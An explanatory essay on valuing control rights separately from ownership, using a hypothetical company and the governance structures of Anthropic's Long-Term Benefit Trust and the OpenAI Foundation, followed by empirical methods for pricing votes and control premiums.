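# How to price control of a frontier AI company separately from ownership of it

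## What does it mean to separate control of a company from ownership of it?

A share in a company normally gives its owner a cash-flow right and a control right. The cash-flow right is a claim on dividends, on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and on any other profits. The control right is a power over the company's decisions, which for most shareholders is a vote. The two usually come in fixed proportion, so a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes, and people rarely need to work out what each right is worth separately.

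Some frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable AI systems, have separated control from ownership. A trust with no claim on profits elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. Each body must use its power for a stated mission, so that people bound by that mission have final say over who runs the company. This power is hard to value because standard methods price expected cash, and the power to appoint directors doesn't bring in any by itself.

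### Splitting the bundle

Most scholars regard the vote as a shareholder's most important contractual right, according to *One Share*, a survey of the theory by Burkart and Lee (2008). Yet many companies do not follow the principle of one vote per share. More than a third of the 300 largest European companies departed from it in 2005, as did about 6 percent of listed companies in the United States and 22 percent of those on the Toronto exchange. Companies in ancient Rome already issued shares with one set of voting rights to the wealthy and another to the wider public. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies with non-voting stock from 1926, but dropped its one-share-one-vote rule in 1986 because rival exchanges did not have one.

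The simplest way to separate control from ownership is to do it in the charter, the document that creates the company and sets the rights of each class of stock. Fox Corporation, for example, has dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes with different votes per share. Its Class B stock has one vote per share, as the Delaware courts recorded in a case about the company, and its Class A stock has none, with a few exceptions.

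Contracts can separate control from ownership more precisely. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the agreements behind 213 investments that venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. The investors and founders had bargained separately over cash flow, board seats, votes and the right to be paid first in a liquidation. Many of these rights also depended on performance: investors took full control if the company did badly, but gave up most of their control and kept their claim on the profits if it did very well. Venture capitalists invest for financial returns and get few private benefits from running a company (gains that go to whoever is in charge and that other shareholders do not share), yet they still negotiated control separately.

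### A company with one special share

Lantern, an invented company, has 100 ordinary shares that trade at $10 each, so the market values it at $1,000. The ordinary shareholders elect three of its seven directors. The holder of a single special share elects the other four, and only that holder can remove them without cause. The special share pays no dividend, gets nothing if someone buys the company, and has no vote on anything else. Lawyers would call it a golden share, which is a share with special appointment or veto powers and little or no economic value.

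The usual formula sets the value of a share equal to the payments its owner can expect, each discounted for the wait and the risk:

V = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here D is the payment in each year and r is the discount rate. For an ordinary Lantern share, the sum comes to $10. For the special share, every D is zero, so V is zero at any discount rate, and an accountant might record the share at a cent.

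Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, the board manages the company or directs those who do, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A quorum at Lantern is four of the seven directors, so the four special directors could hold a valid meeting without the other three. Because boards hire and fire chief executives, the owner of the one-cent share decides who runs a $1,000 company. Somebody who bought all 100 ordinary shares would be entitled to every dollar of profit but would still have only three of the seven seats.

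Real charters come close to this. Under the charter in *Insituform of North America v. Chandler*, the Class A shares bought by the public elected a third of the directors, while Class B shares issued to a single offshore company elected two-thirds. At Anthropic, the trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). About three weeks later, the company filed the preliminary prospectus for its public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's stock as having no economic rights.

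The side with more seats does not always control the board, though. Delaware allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. If each of Lantern's three ordinary directors had two votes, they would outvote the four special directors six to four. A charter can also require more than a simple majority. If Lantern's required five votes out of seven to approve a new product, the three ordinary directors could together block any new product.

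### Appointing, removing and blocking

An appointment right is the power to choose some or all of a company's directors, and usually to remove them. It gives its holder indirect influence over everything the board decides, from the budget to the choice of chief executive. Lantern's special shareholder picks four directors, but those directors owe their duties to the company and may well vote in ways the special shareholder regrets.

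The power to remove directors lets the shareholder who appoints them keep influence over them after they take office. By default in Delaware, when one class of stock elects a director, only that class can vote the director out without cause. But if the company staggers its board, so that a third of the directors come up for election each year, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If Lantern had a staggered board, a special shareholder who lost faith in all four directors might need three annual meetings to replace them, which is a serious defect in a power meant for emergencies.

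A veto right is the power to block a listed kind of decision by refusing consent. Suppose Lantern's special share carried no board seats but let its holder veto a sale of the company, a change to the company's stated purpose, and the release of any product that had failed a set safety test. The holder could stop a sale without persuading any directors. But it could not stop a chief executive from halving the budget for safety testing, because budgets are not on the list, and it could not use its veto to make the company start anything.

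Economists have often modelled shared ownership and veto rights as the same thing. *When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts this for two parties with one decision between them, where the only options are that either party decides alone or both must agree. With many decisions, the two differ, because shared ownership bundles powers that the parties could have assigned separately, while a veto can be limited to a few chosen matters. Control of Lantern therefore can't be priced in general, since the price depends on which decisions the right covers.

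It also depends on whether the right would survive a lawsuit. In *Johnston v. Pedersen*, a company's directors issued preferred stock whose holders had to consent before anyone could replace the board. The Delaware judge found that the directors honestly believed they were acting in the company's interest, but that they breached their duty of loyalty by designing the stock to stop a group of rebel shareholders from winning a vote. The judge refused to enforce the veto.

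### Companies and holders with a purpose

Lantern could be an ordinary corporation, and its special share could belong to anyone. The AI companies have changed both of those things.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this helps the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. This duty is loose, since a director meets it with any informed and disinterested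 decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares (or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less) can sue to enforce it, so the public that is meant to benefit cannot. Lantern has 101 shares outstanding, so a suit would require three, and the special shareholder, who has one, could not sue alone.

The first court ruling on these duties, issued on July 29, 2026, concerned a sale of control. A private public benefit corporation had raised money from two existing investors through debt that, once converted into stock, would lift their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, partly because they said the directors had not properly tested the market for a better deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.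 The judge held that this cannot be the sole aim in a public benefit corporation and dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The form therefore gives directors wide discretion, so who they are and who picks them matter more than in an ordinary corporation.

One candidate for picking them is a purpose trust. In a familiar kind of trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal in place of those people. Delaware allows such a trust to have no identifiable beneficiary, and its property may go only to its intended use. Somebody still has to be able to challenge the trustees, so the trust's terms, or failing that a court, can appoint an "enforcer". Under the Delaware General Assembly's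 *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, the enforcer must by default act as a fiduciary, that is, for the trust's ends and not for personal gain. Some owners of ordinary businesses also use purpose trusts because, according to the Oregon State Bar (2025), the people who make the decisions do not directly gain from higher profits. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. Its designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its terms let the company itself, and large and long-standing groups of stockholders, act as enforcers. This is slightly odd, since parties with a financial interest police a body that has none.

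A charity can also hold the special share. Charities must spend their assets on charitable purposes and may not pay out profits to insiders, and in the United States a state attorney general usually supervises them. Delaware does not let a nonprofit corporation merge with a public benefit corporation, so a charity that wants to steer one must do so from outside, through stock or contracts. Unlike a trust like Anthropic's, a charity often owns a large economic stake as well. If a foundation owns 30 of Lantern's ordinary shares along with the special one, its accounts will show $300 for the ordinary shares and about a cent for control. Its grants will then depend on Lantern's profits, which may influence its judgment when safety and revenue conflict.

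Trusts, charities and foundations in this position are mission-bound holders, meaning they must use their control rights for a stated purpose and not for profit. Under the Delaware Code (2023), a judge who changes or ends a charitable or purpose trust must still direct its property to purposes consistent with those of the person who set it up, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

### Who needs a price

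Where a company has voting and non-voting stock, Burkart and Lee note, a bidder makes an offer only for the voting stock, because the rest does not help it gain control. At Lantern, even the voting stock would not give a bidder control without the special share. If a bidder already owns all 100 ordinary shares and believes the company would be worth $1,200 with its own people in charge, its reservation price for the special share, the most it would pay, is $200. A bidder with no ordinary shares would gain only the private benefits it could extract from being in charge. Such benefits can be large, and Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives an average of 14 percent of a company's equity value across 393 sales of controlling blocks. The same share is therefore worth different amounts to different buyers, and none of these amounts matches its accounting value of one cent.

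A trustee approached by such a bidder also has a reservation price, the lowest offer the trust could accept, but it is much harder to work out. The trustee doesn't personally benefit from the money, and the trust can use it only for its mission, so the money has to do more for that mission than the four board seats would have done. If the seller is a charity, its regulator has to check the price, because a charity that sold control for book value would be giving away something a buyer might value at $200.

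Public investors buy ordinary shares knowing that someone else will choose most of the board, and they have to decide how much less, if anything, to pay for them. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of its public stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The right adjustment may not be a discount, because directors could lose shareholders money by turning down profitable but risky products or save them money by preventing a disaster.

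Tax authorities face the problem whenever such a share changes hands as a gift, as pay or in a sale between related parties. They usually value it at fair market value, the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree. If the holder's own rules forbid it to sell, there is no willing seller, so this standard gives no clear value.

All of these people need to know what the right is worth, and to whom. The mission-bound holder must also decide whether it can sell the right without weakening the oversight that the right exists to provide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for oversight of AI companies. It defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who must answer for it if they fail to. The power to warn or to publish a report does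 not qualify. Selling Lantern's special share would give the power to stop decisions to a buyer who would want to recover what it paid. The bidder offers $200 because it expects to run the company differently from the present board. If that means releasing the products that the board has been holding back, the bidder would be paying to end the oversight.

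## Which control rights do mission-bound bodies hold at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic's board, like Lantern's, has seven seats, four of them filled by a body that gets none of the profits. Lantern has one special share, while Anthropic has special classes of stock for its trust, its founders and its employees, and some of these classes limit what the others can do. OpenAI concentrates more of the power in its nonprofit foundation, which appoints the whole board of the business and can veto six kinds of decision. A committee of the foundation's own board can also stop the release of a model.

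### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in Anthropic's public offering, which closed on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The public can buy only Class A, one of the company's five share classes. The table below follows Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed about two and a half weeks before trading began.

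| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
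| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no general vote on those shares, which are Class N. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4 percent. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N in a private sale alongside the offering. Anthropic also put about 5 percent of the company, in Class N stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

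A Class N share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer can then vote, but Class A holders together still have only 49.9 percent of the vote. Suppliers that own Class N shares have some influence through their contracts, which govern matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

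### The founders' share

Anthropic has two separate voting systems, and their percentages can't be added together (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In the general vote, stockholders decide on shareholder proposals and elect three of the seven directors. The trust alone elects the other four.

The number of votes attached to the founders' single Class F share changes with the number of Class A shares. If the Class A holders have A votes between them, the founders' share has

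F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the founders' share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If the company issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 12.05 billion votes, so issuing more stock never dilutes the founders' majority. Lichtenberg estimates that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they could do so and still control the general vote.

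Anthropic calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike the trust, they also own roughly a tenth of the company and stand to profit from it.

The founders vote the share as a group, by a majority of the members of Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, while the Class A votes divided 70 to 30 in favour, the founders' votes would also divide 70 to 30. The proposal would pass, and the public would in effect have decided it.

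The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days in a row. If only three remained and the majority rule still applied, two people would control the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms once Class F no longer exists. This is the kind of staggered board that would have slowed down Lantern's special shareholder, so the trust's power to dismiss a director at will would then depend on the exact wording of Anthropic's charter.

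The founders' share also matters to anyone trying to buy the company. A merger in Delaware normally needs the board's approval and then a stockholder vote. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could withhold the board's approval, and the founders could block the stockholder vote. Even a bidder that had bought every Class A and Class N share would still need the consent of both groups. At Lantern, the bidder would pay up to $200 for the special share because no one else could block the plan. If two holders could block it, each could ask for most of the $200, so the trust couldn't count on getting the whole sum.

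### What the trust can do

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created Class T in 2023 and gave the trust the right to fill a number of board seats that would grow to a majority within four years as Anthropic passed certain dates and funding milestones. The trust has had the right to fill four seats since February 2026. Class T has no expiry date.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. The four trustees are the economist Ben Bernanke, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees hold no equity in the company when it announced that Bernanke had joined. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, argues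 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The membership lends his criticism some support, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, even though Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have.

Before they appoint a new trustee, the existing trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which cannot veto the appointment, at least according to Zinner's account of the prospectus. One member of the committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies as one because the trust controls a majority of the board. The trust's control has therefore allowed an executive to sit on the committee.

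Accounts differ on what the trust can do beyond electing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, says the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic describes narrower powers in its filings. Class T has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and the company says trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, who can ignore the advice. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would vote to stop it.

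According to loops, the charter that applied before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Without this notice, trustees who meet only occasionally might learn of a decision too late to change the board.

The right to fill four seats is also worth less when one is empty, which a valuation based only on the trust's legal terms would miss. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the other stockholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months, the trust's directors could not have won a vote against the other three, who included the chief executive.

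The value of the trust's right to appoint directors also depends on its governing agreement and a separate "Voting Agreement." Neither was public in early October, and loops suggests that the Voting Agreement might limit whom the trust can choose. A right to appoint anyone is worth more than a right to pick from someone else's list, both to a buyer and to a trustee who wants directors willing to delay a product.

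### The seat that can go to an employee vote

Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats, unlike the other three, carries an additional approval requirement, and a contested choice for it can go to a vote of the employees who hold Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the company was planning to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

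The founders already decide three of the seven seats through their share, so one more would give them a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. How far they can do so depends on what happens after the employees reject the trust's candidate. If the trust then nominates someone else, the founders and employees can pressure it by repeatedly rejecting its candidates, but they can't install their own. A long dispute would still leave the seat empty and the rest of the board split three to three. If the old rule on ties survived the listing, the chief executive would then break ties, and the trust would lack a working majority until the dispute ended.

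It is hard to predict whether employees would use this vote to protect safety. Class E pays them nothing, but many own other stock in the company and could lose money if the board delayed a product. However, some know far more than any trustee about how a model behaves in testing, and a safety-minded workforce might reject a weak candidate the trustees had accepted.

The trust can fill three of the seven board seats without this extra step, but it needs a fourth for a majority. Most of what a bidder would pay for Class T therefore depends on that fourth seat.

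### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI also has a Class N, and it does almost the opposite job. Anthropic's Class N gives business partners a claim on profits without a general vote. OpenAI's gives the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, power over the board of the business, which is a public benefit corporation. (The Foundation's economic stake is separate: about 26 percent of the company at the 2025 restructuring, plus a warrant for more shares.)

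The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sets out the main terms. The attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the restructuring provided that OpenAI's account of it was accurate and complete. As long as the Foundation holds Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the directors of the business. Investors, founders and employees have no right to appoint directors.

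The wording on removal is weaker. The Foundation's board has "the power and authority" to remove directors, but the word "sole" is missing, which leaves open whether other stockholders can remove them too. Delaware's default rule would favour the Foundation, because it elects the directors. But one clause in the memorandum suggests others may have some role. It restricts the creation of stock that can vote on the election of directors but makes an exception for Class B stock, which would be unnecessary if Class B had no such vote. A right to vote on removal might explain the exception, though the memorandum doesn't mention one.

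If other stockholders did have that right, they could remove every director but not appoint replacements. The Foundation could appoint similar directors the next day, or the same ones if the charter allowed it. Investors could therefore disrupt the Foundation's control and bargain with the Foundation, but not take control themselves. Even so, directors may be reluctant to block a profitable product if the people who would lose money can dismiss them.

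### Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval

While it holds Class N, the Foundation must give written approval before the business can do any of the following:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the rules on how its board operates.
2. Amend the part of its charter that states its mission, which must be identical to the Foundation's.
3. Agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that startup charters commonly use for a merger or sale that gives control to new owners, or sell material assets of the whole group.
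4. Issue more Class N stock, which could otherwise create a second holder with the same powers.
5. Create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, or give existing stock such a vote. The exception covers new Class B shares for acquisitions and an increase in the authorized number of Class B shares.
6. Change the charter or bylaws, including by merger, in a way that does disproportionate harm to the rights of the Class N holder.

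Items 4 to 6 protect the Foundation's power over the board, and item 2 protects the purpose that power is meant to serve. Item 3 is the most valuable to a bidder because no one could buy OpenAI without the Foundation's consent, even if every other stockholder agreed to sell. The list does not cover spending, the choice of chief executive or the sale of stock that carries no rights over directors. The Foundation has to rely on the directors it appoints for those decisions.

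Going public isn't on the list either. OpenAI said on June 8, 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1, a draft registration for a public offering, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It had not decided on the timing and said "it may be a while". If the shares sold to the public carried no vote on directors, the listing by itself would not seem to need the Foundation's written approval. If OpenAI copied Anthropic and gave its leaders a special share that elects some of the board, items 5 and 6 would probably both apply.

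The business must also give the Foundation, free of charge, any research, models, technology and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the business can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. This right doesn't fit neatly under either control or cash flow. It could save the Foundation a great deal of money but would never appear as a dividend, so a valuation that added the market price of the Foundation's stock to a price for its control rights would omit it.

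### Stopping a release

Neither Anthropic's Class T nor OpenAI's Class N includes a direct veto over products, but OpenAI created one separately. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models safely, and can require changes "up to and including halting the release" of a model or AI system, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, who was Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the business. The chair may observe all meetings of the business's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the business's directors, including anything they receive on safety and security. The independence of the committee's other members depends on how many directors sit on both boards.

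This veto has a different legal basis from the Foundation's other powers. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The restructuring terms then called for a contract between the Foundation and the business that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. In principle, the Foundation could therefore sell its right to appoint directors and keep the safety veto, or do the reverse. Anthropic's trust could not separate the two, because any influence it has over releases comes through the directors it elects.

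At OpenAI, the Foundation's power to appoint the board and its safety veto support each other. The safety committee needs accurate information and cooperation from the people who run the business, and they answer to the board. If a buyer appointed the board instead, its directors might comply with the contract but dispute whether each release raised a safety issue at all. The veto would therefore be worth less to the Foundation if it lost the power to appoint the board.

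OpenAI's charter also requires the board of the business and members of the Safety and Security Committee to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. If a model failed a security test and a three-month delay would cost $500 million in sales, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss. Anthropic's directors, including those the trust elected, would have a duty to balance the stockholders' loss against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected.

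That is a much stricter duty, but it applies only to what counts as a safety or security issue. Directors who cut the testing budget could describe this as ordinary cost control and weigh profits as usual. Stockholders would have little reason to sue over a decision that made them money. California's attorney general might sue, since disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But he would first have to find out what the directors had considered.

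### The two bodies compared

The comparison below covers only the trust and the Foundation. It leaves out Anthropic's founders, who control the general vote and whose consent a buyer of the company would also need.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Four of seven directors; one seat needs extra approval, and a contested choice can go to an employee vote | All directors of the business |
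| Removal | Generally, the directors it elects | Directors of the business, though other stockholders may also have a right to remove them |
| Veto | None over company decisions in Anthropic's description of Class T; it acts through its directors | Six listed matters, plus the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases |
| Economic stake | None, and trustees hold no Anthropic equity | About 26% at the 2025 restructuring, plus a warrant |
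| Expiry | No fixed date | No fixed date; the Class N rights last while the Foundation holds the stock, and its board decides whether to give it up |

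## What do investors pay for votes and for control?

Neither Anthropic's Class T share nor OpenAI's Class N stock trades, so neither has a market price. But investors buy and sell other votes and controlling stakes, and since at least the early 1980s economists have measured what they pay. The estimates run from slightly below zero to 65 percent of a company's equity value. Much of that spread arises because some methods use sales of enough shares to run a company, while others measure the price of one extra vote at one meeting.

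### Sales of controlling blocks

Large shareholders sometimes sell a block of shares in a listed company privately. Buyers who expect to run the company often pay more than the market price, and the extra price per share is the control premium. They would have little reason to pay it if the block brought them only the dividends and other cash that every shareholder gets. Barclay and Holderness pioneered this measure in 1989, finding that buyers in 63 block trades from 1978 to 1982 paid on average 16 percent more than the market price after the trade was announced.

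The comparison uses the price after the announcement because by then other investors know who will be in charge. That price reflects the profits they expect to share under the new owner, so anything the buyer pays above it should be for benefits that the other shareholders won't get.

Suppose a buyer pays $120 a share for 40 percent of a company, and the shares then trade at $100. The control premium is 20 percent, but it applies to only 40 percent of the stock. As a fraction of the whole company's equity,

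value of control = α × (block price − market price) / market price = 0.40 × (120 − 100) / 100 = 8%

where α is the block's share of the equity. If the company has a million shares, the buyer has paid $48 million for stock that would cost $40 million at the market price. The extra $8 million is 8 percent of a $100 million company.

The 14 percent average that Chicago Booth reported comes from this calculation. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied it to 393 block sales in 39 countries, and the country averages ran from −4 percent to +65 percent. In the 2002 working paper behind the article, which used 412 sales from 1990 to 2000, they named Japan as the lowest and Brazil as the highest. Control was worth more than 25 percent of equity in ten countries, including Italy, Israel and Mexico, and 3 percent or less in fourteen, including the United States, Canada and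 Britain. The overall average is 14 percent when every country counts equally and 10 percent when every sale does.

In a fairly typical Israeli sale of a controlling stake, the Ofer brothers' investment company bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation in January 1999 for 508 shekels a share. The stock traded at 363 shekels after the announcement, so the buyers paid a 40 percent premium on 53 percent of the equity. This puts the value of control at 21 percent of the company's market value.

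The low British estimate covers no majority stakes. British rules require anyone who buys 30 percent or more of a company to offer the other shareholders the same terms, which ties the block price to the market price, so Dyck and Zingales used only British blocks below 30 percent. Across all countries, a block with more than half the votes raised the value of control by 9.6 percentage points of equity, but among the 47 American sales the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

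### What the buyer is paying for

The private benefits of control include the pleasure of being in charge and perks such as company jets. Dyck and Zingales doubt that either explains premiums of many millions of dollars, and they give more weight to small, deniable transfers. A controlling shareholder can have the company slightly overpay another business the shareholder owns, and outsiders will struggle to prove in court what the fair price was. The shareholder can also learn of an opportunity through the company and pursue it elsewhere. If a cloud provider controlled an AI developer, for example, it could gain a great deal by slightly raising the price it charges the developer for computing.

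These gains are hard to measure directly, since shareholders who could document them could sue to stop them. Control can also harm its owner, who has a lot of wealth tied up in one company and may suffer legal or reputational damage if it fails. The value of control was 5.5 percentage points lower at companies in financial distress, which helps explain why some estimates are negative.

The price also depends on bargaining. Dyck and Zingales write the price of the whole block as

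P = λ(B′ + αY′) + (1 − λ)(B + αY)

B′ and B are the private benefits to the buyer and the seller. Y′ and Y are the values of all the company's shares, excluding private benefits, under the buyer and under the seller. λ is the seller's bargaining power, which ranges from 0, where the seller gets only its reservation price, to 1, where it gets everything the block is worth to the buyer. The estimate of λ was about 0.63, so sellers captured nearly two-thirds of the gains from trade.

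The simple formula therefore understates private benefits when the buyer is expected to run the company better. The market price rises by the full improvement, but the buyer pays the seller for only part of it. Adding α(1 − λ)(Y′ − Y) corrects for this. In the example above, if the shares had been worth $94 under the old owner, the correction would add 0.40 × 0.37 × 6, or about 0.9 percentage points, and bring the value of control to 8.9 percent. For the United States, it raises the average from 1.8 to 3.5 percent.

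*The determinants of the block premium and of private benefits of control* uses a different model of block pricing, which allows for blocks sold at a discount as well as at a premium. It also estimates low private benefits, at 3 percent of the target's market value, and finds that they rise with the amount of cash the company holds.

For a company worth $1 trillion, control would be worth $18 billion at the uncorrected American average and $140 billion at the international average. I would not use either figure for a frontier AI company, because its size and the opportunities open to its controllers are very different from those of a typical target from the 1990s. The sample also includes only owners who agreed to sell, so it may leave out those who valued control most.

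The holder of Class T gets no share of the profits, so α in the bargaining formula is zero and the price reduces to λB′ + (1 − λ)B, all of it for control. But B is the seller's private benefit, and the trustees aren't supposed to have one. Setting B to zero would give a price of about 63 percent of whatever the buyer could extract. It would also imply that the trust should accept any positive offer, because the formula has no term for a seller who values control for what it prevents.

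### Price gaps between share classes

Dual-class companies offer a way to price votes without waiting for a block sale. If two classes of stock pay the same dividends and only one can vote, the difference in price is the voting premium:

voting premium = (voting price − non-voting price) / non-voting price

If voting shares trade at $110 and non-voting shares at $100, the voting premium is 10 percent. If both classes vote, the price of one vote is the price gap divided by the difference in votes per share. For example, if a share with ten votes costs $109 and a share with one vote costs $100, the nine extra votes cost $9. Each vote is therefore worth $1, and the cash-flow right is worth $99.

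Most people who buy voting shares on an exchange will never run the company. The usual explanation for why they pay more for these shares than for nonvoting ones is that they expect to sell to someone who wants control. If investors see a 10 percent chance that bidders will pay $40 more for each voting share, the vote is worth about $4 today, before any discount for the wait. To infer the value of control from the $4, a researcher has to estimate that probability and how decisive the votes would be. Zingales (1995) found that the American premium was very small on average but rose sharply where control was contested, as this explanation predicts.

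Viacom, the American media company, had one of the larger premiums on voting shares. Slides from a talk by the finance scholar Yermack put it at 20.3 percent around 2011, when the company's controlling shareholder was 88. Investors may have expected control to change hands soon.

Nenova (2003) compared share classes in 18 countries. Dyck and Zingales describe her results as remarkably similar to theirs overall, but the two methods give very different estimates for some countries. An earlier version of her study put the value of control at 23 percent of equity in both Brazil and Australia, whereas block sales gave 65 percent for Brazil and 2 percent for Australia. Dyck and Zingales attribute the differences to selection, because companies choose whether to have two share classes and those that do are not typical.

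Takeovers can't account for the whole premium either. Since the 1990s, many countries have required bidders to treat all share classes equally when control changes, yet voting shares there still cost more. In *The Voting Premium*, Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) used seven studies of what voting shares had earned in takeovers. They multiplied the extra payment to voting shareholders by how often bidders acquired such companies and got an expected gain of about 6 percent, compared with an average market premium of about 22 percent. The calculation is rough because it ignores discounting and takeovers after the studies ended, but it leaves most of the premium unexplained.

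Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares are poor candidates for this method, even though they differ in votes but not in their claim on profits. Only Class A is listed, and an outside buyer of Class N would end up with Class A anyway. Even if a price gap between the two reflected only their difference in votes, it would measure the value of the general vote, in which Class T takes no part.

### Non-voting shares built from options

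In *The Market Value of Corporate Votes*, Kalay, Karakaş and Pant (2014) priced votes at companies with only one class of stock. They compared each share with a synthetic one, a set of financial contracts that copies the share's cash flows but carries no vote.

The recipe uses two options with the same expiry date and the same strike price, K. The investor buys a call option, which gives the right to buy the share for K, and sells a put option, which obliges the investor to buy the share for K if the put's holder wishes. The investor also puts enough money in a safe bond to have K at expiry. If the share ends above K, the investor uses the call to buy it, and if it ends below K, the put's holder makes the investor buy it. Either way, the investor pays K and gets the share, but has had no vote in the meantime.

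If votes were worthless, the share and the copy would cost the same. This is put-call parity:

S = C − P + PV(K)

S is the price of the share, C the call, P the put and PV(K) the present value of the strike price. (If the company pays dividends before expiry, their present value goes on the right-hand side too, because option holders don't receive them.) The value of the vote until expiry is whatever is left over:

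value of vote = S − [C − P + PV(K)]

For example, a share might trade at $100 and have six-month options with a strike price of $100. If the call costs $6.00, the put costs $4.40 and the bond costs $98.00, an investor can copy the share without its vote for $99.60 by buying the call and the bond and selling the put. The right to vote for six months is then worth 40 cents, or 0.4 percent of the share price.

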